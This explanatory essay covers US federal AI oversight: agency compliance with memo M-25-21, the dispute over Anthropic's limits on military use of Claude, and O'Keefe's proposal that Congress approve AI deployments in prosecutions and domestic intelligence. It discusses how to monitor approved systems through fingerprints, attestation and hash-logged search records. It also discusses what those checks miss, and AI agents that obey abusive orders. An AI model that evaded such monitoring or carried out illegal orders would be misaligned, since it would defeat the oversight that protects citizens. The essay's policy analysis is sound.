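These figures probably make compliance look worse than it is. Agencies left the field blank for about 71% of the systems, but a blank field doesn't mean the agency did nothing. Some systems aren't in use yet, and the count may not include updates that agencies posted in April.

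### Waivers and reclassification

A Chief AI Officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. The memorandum makes the same officer who grants waivers responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Small, short pilots don't need a waiver if the officer certifies them.

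Agencies have used few waivers so far. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a system that the Department of Energy did not classify as high-impact.

Reclassifying a system also removes the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. Hiring is a harder case because screening before employment is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces in full. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office nevertheless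 thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the stricter category.

### After the April deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems and withdrew or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review.

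The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update, so the public knows least about some of the uses that can deprive people of their liberty. The two departments account for 169 of the 445 high-impact systems in AI Analytics' count. Among them is Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search for a match in a database.

Human oversight also needs staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department technology official who reached that conclusion after workforce reductions. If an agency ignores the memorandum, people it harms probably can't sue on that ground, because the text creates no rights for the public.

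The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that covers intelligence work, military command and weapons. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact practices for any of their systems, and the Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory. The department has its own policy on responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the department had reported 378 uses of AI internally. The report also found that the department still had to define roles in its main forum for resolving problems with responsible AI. GAO also recommended that the department act to meet its staffing needs in this area.

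### Anthropic's two limits

Some limits on military AI have instead come from suppliers' contracts. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

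Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to wage war without human control, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems and from its contractors' work on them.

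Two courts have since reached opposite results under the two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the designation under the narrower law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. It also finds no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its models.

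On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent some national-security uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter under this law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress didn't mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

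Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

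### The weakness of limits set by contract

Anthropic's limits were hard to enforce even before the dispute. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. If an official had used the model to search Americans' private records, Anthropic might never have found out.

A contract also binds only the supplier and customer who sign it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Henderson warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argues that companies' red lines are mostly signals unless enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them. It also warns that "lawful" is a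 low standard, because an agency could legally obtain several datasets and use AI to combine them into something much more intrusive.

The government also reasonably objects that a supplier can change a model's behaviour in its next version. The department can't avoid updates forever because, in the majority's words, it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Elected officials also have a better claim than a company to decide how the military operates, and Anthropic accepted that such decisions belong to the department. A law passed by Congress would meet this objection and apply to every supplier.

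### A ban unless Congress approves

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a law in which Congress would name certain "Protected Use Cases" and prohibit AI in them by default. A president who wanted an exception would have to request it for one specific deployment, and Congress would grant it by passing an ordinary law. The existing Posse Comitatus Act similarly prohibits the use of regular troops for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

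The candidates O'Keefe suggests for the list are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and military deployments inside the United States. Many agencies could be wholly exempt. Congress would approve "narrow" AI systems in advance, along with the testing and development of new systems. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who willfully helped them.

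The main argument is that a president who wants to persecute opponents needs investigators and prosecutors to carry out the orders, and some of them will refuse, leak or resign. They can also go to prison for breaking the law. An AI system that replaced them would not be deterred by prison, and its developers could build it to obey every order. A single system could eventually do the work of a whole department, so it could do far more harm than one dishonest official.

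O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, mortgage applications, public camera footage and other lawfully collected information to find possible crimes and decide whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of real offences. A government could then prosecute its opponents and ignore its allies' offences, and the defendants would find it very hard to prove in court that prosecutors had singled them out.

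### What an application would contain

Suppose the Justice Department wants a system that searches several agencies' records for fraud. O'Keefe's proposal describes the parts of an application in general terms, and the details here are invented:

| Part of the application | Details for the fraud system |
|---|---|
| System | The model, the software around it and the test results |
| Guardrails | No searches based on political donations; no private messages without a warrant |
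| Authorised uses and users | Fraud against federal programmes only; 200 trained investigators |
| Oversight | A monthly report to Congress on who ran searches and whom they concerned |
| Permitted changes | Security repairs and a better interface, but no new types of crime |
| Expiry | Two years after approval |

Congress could negotiate over each part before voting. It might limit the system to one region at first and expand it later, or make the approval end if any safeguard is breached.

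### The comparison with confirming officials

The Senate confirms the heads of departments but not ordinary employees, because it doesn't have time to examine everyone. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system can do most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department. A confirmation hearing also lets senators judge a person's character, which no statute could define in advance. AI companies already try to give their models good character as well as firm rules, and Congress could examine how well this had worked for a particular system.

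In one respect, congressional approval would be much harder to get than Senate confirmation. A majority of the Senate can confirm an attorney general, but an ordinary law needs both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

Approval could also last too long. A new president has to nominate a new attorney general, but would inherit an AI system that Congress had approved for a predecessor it trusted more. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for approvals of risky systems. Congress could set these a few months after each presidential inauguration, so that it had to reconsider the systems under the new administration.

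### Agents that refuse illegal orders

An earlier proposal, *Law-Following AI* (2025), would build a check into the system itself by requiring AI agents in government roles to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and civil servants should. If an official told the fraud system to open private messages without a warrant, it would refuse.

O'Keefe, who worked on that proposal, still supports it but doesn't think it is enough. The law has gaps, and a capable AI system will be good at finding them. Selective prosecution is especially hard for an agent to recognise. Each order might name a real suspect and a real offence, and the pattern would appear only across hundreds of cases, which different instances of the agent might handle.

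Someone also has to tell the agent what the law means when lawyers disagree. If the administration's lawyers decide, they could interpret the law to allow whatever the president wants. If the supplier decides, a private company is again determining what the government may do. Congressional approval could settle some of these questions before deployment, but not those nobody foresaw.

### Emergencies and secrets

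Passing a law can take months, but after a terrorist attack, investigators might want to use a new system the same day. The proposal allows development and testing without approval, so a system could be ready in advance, but investigators couldn't use it on the case until Congress approved it. Congress could add an emergency exception that expires after, say, 14 days. The EU has a comparable rule that lets police start a search of recorded faces up to 48 hours before authorisation.

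An emergency exception would be easy to abuse, and courts might do little to prevent it. In the Anthropic case, the department claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that the law normally requires. The appeals court held that any error was harmless because the company later had a chance to respond. The exception would be safer with a fixed time limit that the president couldn't renew alone.

Secrecy would not necessarily prevent Congress from reviewing these systems. O'Keefe wants Congress to have its own AI office, with security-cleared staff and secure computers for studying classified systems. Congress could put sensitive details in a classified annex, as it already does with intelligence budgets. But voters would then have to trust a small group of legislators, who might know little about AI and would depend on their staff.

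### Unclear categories

The ban's success would depend on its definitions. A prosecutor might use a chatbot to summarise a case file, check a citation or suggest which suspect to charge. All three could count as using AI in a prosecution, but only the last comes close to the abuse O'Keefe fears. The term "narrow" AI is also unclear, since a face-matching program does only one thing but can still help a government track its opponents.

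Agencies' record under M-25-21 suggests that they would use this uncertainty to their advantage. AI Analytics counted 110 systems in presumed high-impact categories that agencies had decided weren't high-impact. Some of those decisions were surely correct, but the agencies were judging their own systems. Criminal penalties would create the opposite problem, because cautious officials might avoid harmless tools. A definition based on what the system does, such as choosing whom to investigate, would probably work better than one based on the name of the function.

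O'Keefe doesn't discuss the further difficulty of enforcement. The Justice Department normally decides whether to bring federal criminal charges, and it would be one of the main users of the restricted systems. A president who ordered an illegal deployment could also pardon those who carried it out. Suppliers might still hesitate, since they couldn't be sure of a pardon and would have to deal with later administrations.

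### Deadlock in Congress

O'Keefe thinks congressional dysfunction is perhaps the most compelling objection. Under a default ban, a deadlocked Congress would keep even a useful, well-designed system out of service. Investigators might then miss serious crimes while criminals used the same technology freely.

O'Keefe replies that it is hard to imagine the automation of the executive branch going well without stronger oversight from Congress. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their rations, and today's Congress still decides on individual weapons programmes. The proposed AI office would have separate majority and minority staff and some shared staff, so that each party would have experts it trusts. O'Keefe concedes that better resources alone are unlikely to make Congress more active.

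When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, Congress might approve too easily. The majority could pass a broad exception for everything the president wanted. The Senate's 60-vote rule gives some protection, though a majority can change it. Even an easy approval would leave a public record of what Congress had allowed and who voted for it.

### Updates and checks on the running system

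An approval covers a system as it was on the day of the vote, but suppliers may replace their models several times a year. O'Keefe would let Congress list permitted changes, such as security repairs. A new model version is harder to classify because it might fix a flaw but also be more likely to follow abusive orders. Since Congress can't vote on every version, it could let its AI office rerun an agreed set of tests and approve the update if the results stayed within set limits.

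Congress would also need to know that the system in use was the one it had approved. It could require a configuration fingerprint for each approved version and attestation from the computers that run it. These checks would detect a swapped model if the fingerprint covered the model's parameters, but they wouldn't detect misuse of the approved system, such as an investigator using it to search for the president's critics.

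For that, Congress would need a record of who ran each search, whom it concerned and what the official did with the result. The executive branch would have to send the congressional office a cryptographic hash of each record as it was made, so that nobody could change the record later without being detected. Presidents would probably resist giving Congress access to open criminal cases, and innocent suspects have a strong interest in privacy. The office could start with coded names and ask a court to reveal the people behind particular codes if it found a suspicious pattern.

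Current rules on government records may leave gaps. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the National Archives exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from records retention rules. An investigator might describe informally asking a chatbot about a suspect as personal convenience.

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 illustrates why such records matter. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's figure of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that the US military's Maven system had recommended the site as a target. The Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry by late October, and the part AI played was still unresolved. Without a record of what the system recommended, which data it used and what the responsible officer saw, outsiders can't tell how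 far the fault lay with old intelligence, the software or the people who relied on it.

### The case for executive discretion

Supporters of executive discretion can point out that voters elect the president to run the government, and that agencies know their own work better than Congress does. Existing law still applies when an agency uses AI. Investigators need warrants, judges can dismiss cases, and Congress can hold hearings or cut funding. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation partly because it didn't want judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Members of Congress are no better able than judges to make such decisions quickly.

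These are good reasons to keep foreign military operations off the list of protected uses, at least at first, and O'Keefe's candidates don't include such operations. The reasons are weaker for domestic investigations and prosecutions, where speed matters less in most cases because human investigators can carry on while Congress considers an application. Hearings and lawsuits may also come too late for someone who has already spent a year in prison. Congress could try requiring approval for a single function, such as AI that recommends whom to prosecute, and see whether it can decide on one application within a reasonable time.
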